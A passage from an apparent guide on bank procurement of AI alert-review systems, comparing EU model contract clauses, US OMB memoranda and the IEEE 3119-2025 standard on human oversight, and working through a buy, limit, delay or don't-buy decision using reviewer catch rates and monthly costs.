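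The supplier must keep the logs it controls and hand them over when the contract ends, but real-time access is optional. For alert review, a bank should make that access compulsory, because logs handed over after three years come too late to correct most mistakes. The annex on human oversight is left blank for the parties to fill in. A bank could use it to list every downstream system an override must reach and the longest acceptable delay for each.

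The clauses have no official status. The Commission wrote them for public bodies that buy high-risk systems, and most alert-review tools are not high-risk. Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, says the clauses are quickly becoming a reliable source of best practice for private contracts. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, argues that the 2025 update was minor and that the accompanying commentary gives buyers little help in putting the clauses into practice.

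M-25-22 is stronger on testing than on oversight. US agencies should seek demonstrations under realistic conditions, test proposed systems as far as practicable before choosing one, and keep the right to evaluate the system regularly afterwards, for example every quarter. Where practicable, they should also decide in advance what would make them retire it. Human oversight is covered mainly in a companion memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21. Its minimum practices for AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety require suitable human oversight and intervention, training specific to the system, and periodic assessment of the people who operate it. An agency could carry out that assessment with seeded cases, though the memorandum doesn't mention them. Small pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet certain conditions, which is unfortunate because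 staff form their first habits around overrides in a pilot.

Neither memorandum binds private banks, and it is hard to know how well the advice works. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agencies it reviewed weren't yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

The engineering association IEEE (2025) sells a 177-page standard on buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025. It covers defining the problem, preparing the request for bids, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. Its abstract and keywords include risk, metrics and vendor evaluation but not human oversight. IEEE says a training course based on the standard includes 26 tools, such as rubrics for scoring vendors. On the podcast NASPO Pulse, two leaders of the standard, Cari Miller and Gisele Waters, discuss how to turn human oversight into contract clauses and recommend starting with small,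 low-risk pilots. A bank can use the standard to organise a purchase, but should add its own checks of the override.

Neither the EU clauses nor the American memoranda call for buyers to measure a catch rate. A bank that follows them carefully could still choose system B for a team that catches 40% of the system's errors.

### When to buy and when to wait

The bank could also keep its present way of working, without AI. Suppose that analysts without AI would miss 45 cases among the same alerts, and that their reading time and needless escalations cost $200,000 a month. Including the cost of the missed cases, the total is $425,000. In the practised team, B saves $45,600 a month before the licence fee, while A costs $4,900 more than no AI. In the new team, both systems cost more than no AI, so A's advantage over B is not a reason to buy it.

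| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Buy | The system meets the three conditions, the vendor accepts the main contract terms, and the system beats the present process even at the low end of the catch rate's margin of error |
| Buy with limits | The system meets the conditions but is clearly better only for some types of alert, or the result depends on an uncertain catch rate |
| Delay | The bank has no baseline or can't run a trial yet, or its reviewers catch too few errors but could improve with practice |
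| Don't buy | The system fails a condition and the vendor won't fix it before the contract starts, or it loses to the present process even at the high end of the margin |

By this standard, B isn't clearly worth buying, even for the practised team. If the catch rate were 61%, the low end of its margin, B would cost about $469,000 a month, more than the present process. The bank could buy B with limits, such as using it only for the types of alert where reviewers did best, having people decide every case, and signing for no more than a year. Each month of use would add to the evidence on the catch rate.

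The new team should delay the purchase. It can practise on the errors the trial uncovered, drop any speed target that discourages overrides, and repeat the trial a few months later. A vendor may offer a discount to a bank that signs now, but even with a free licence, A would cost the new team $54,900 a month more than working without AI.
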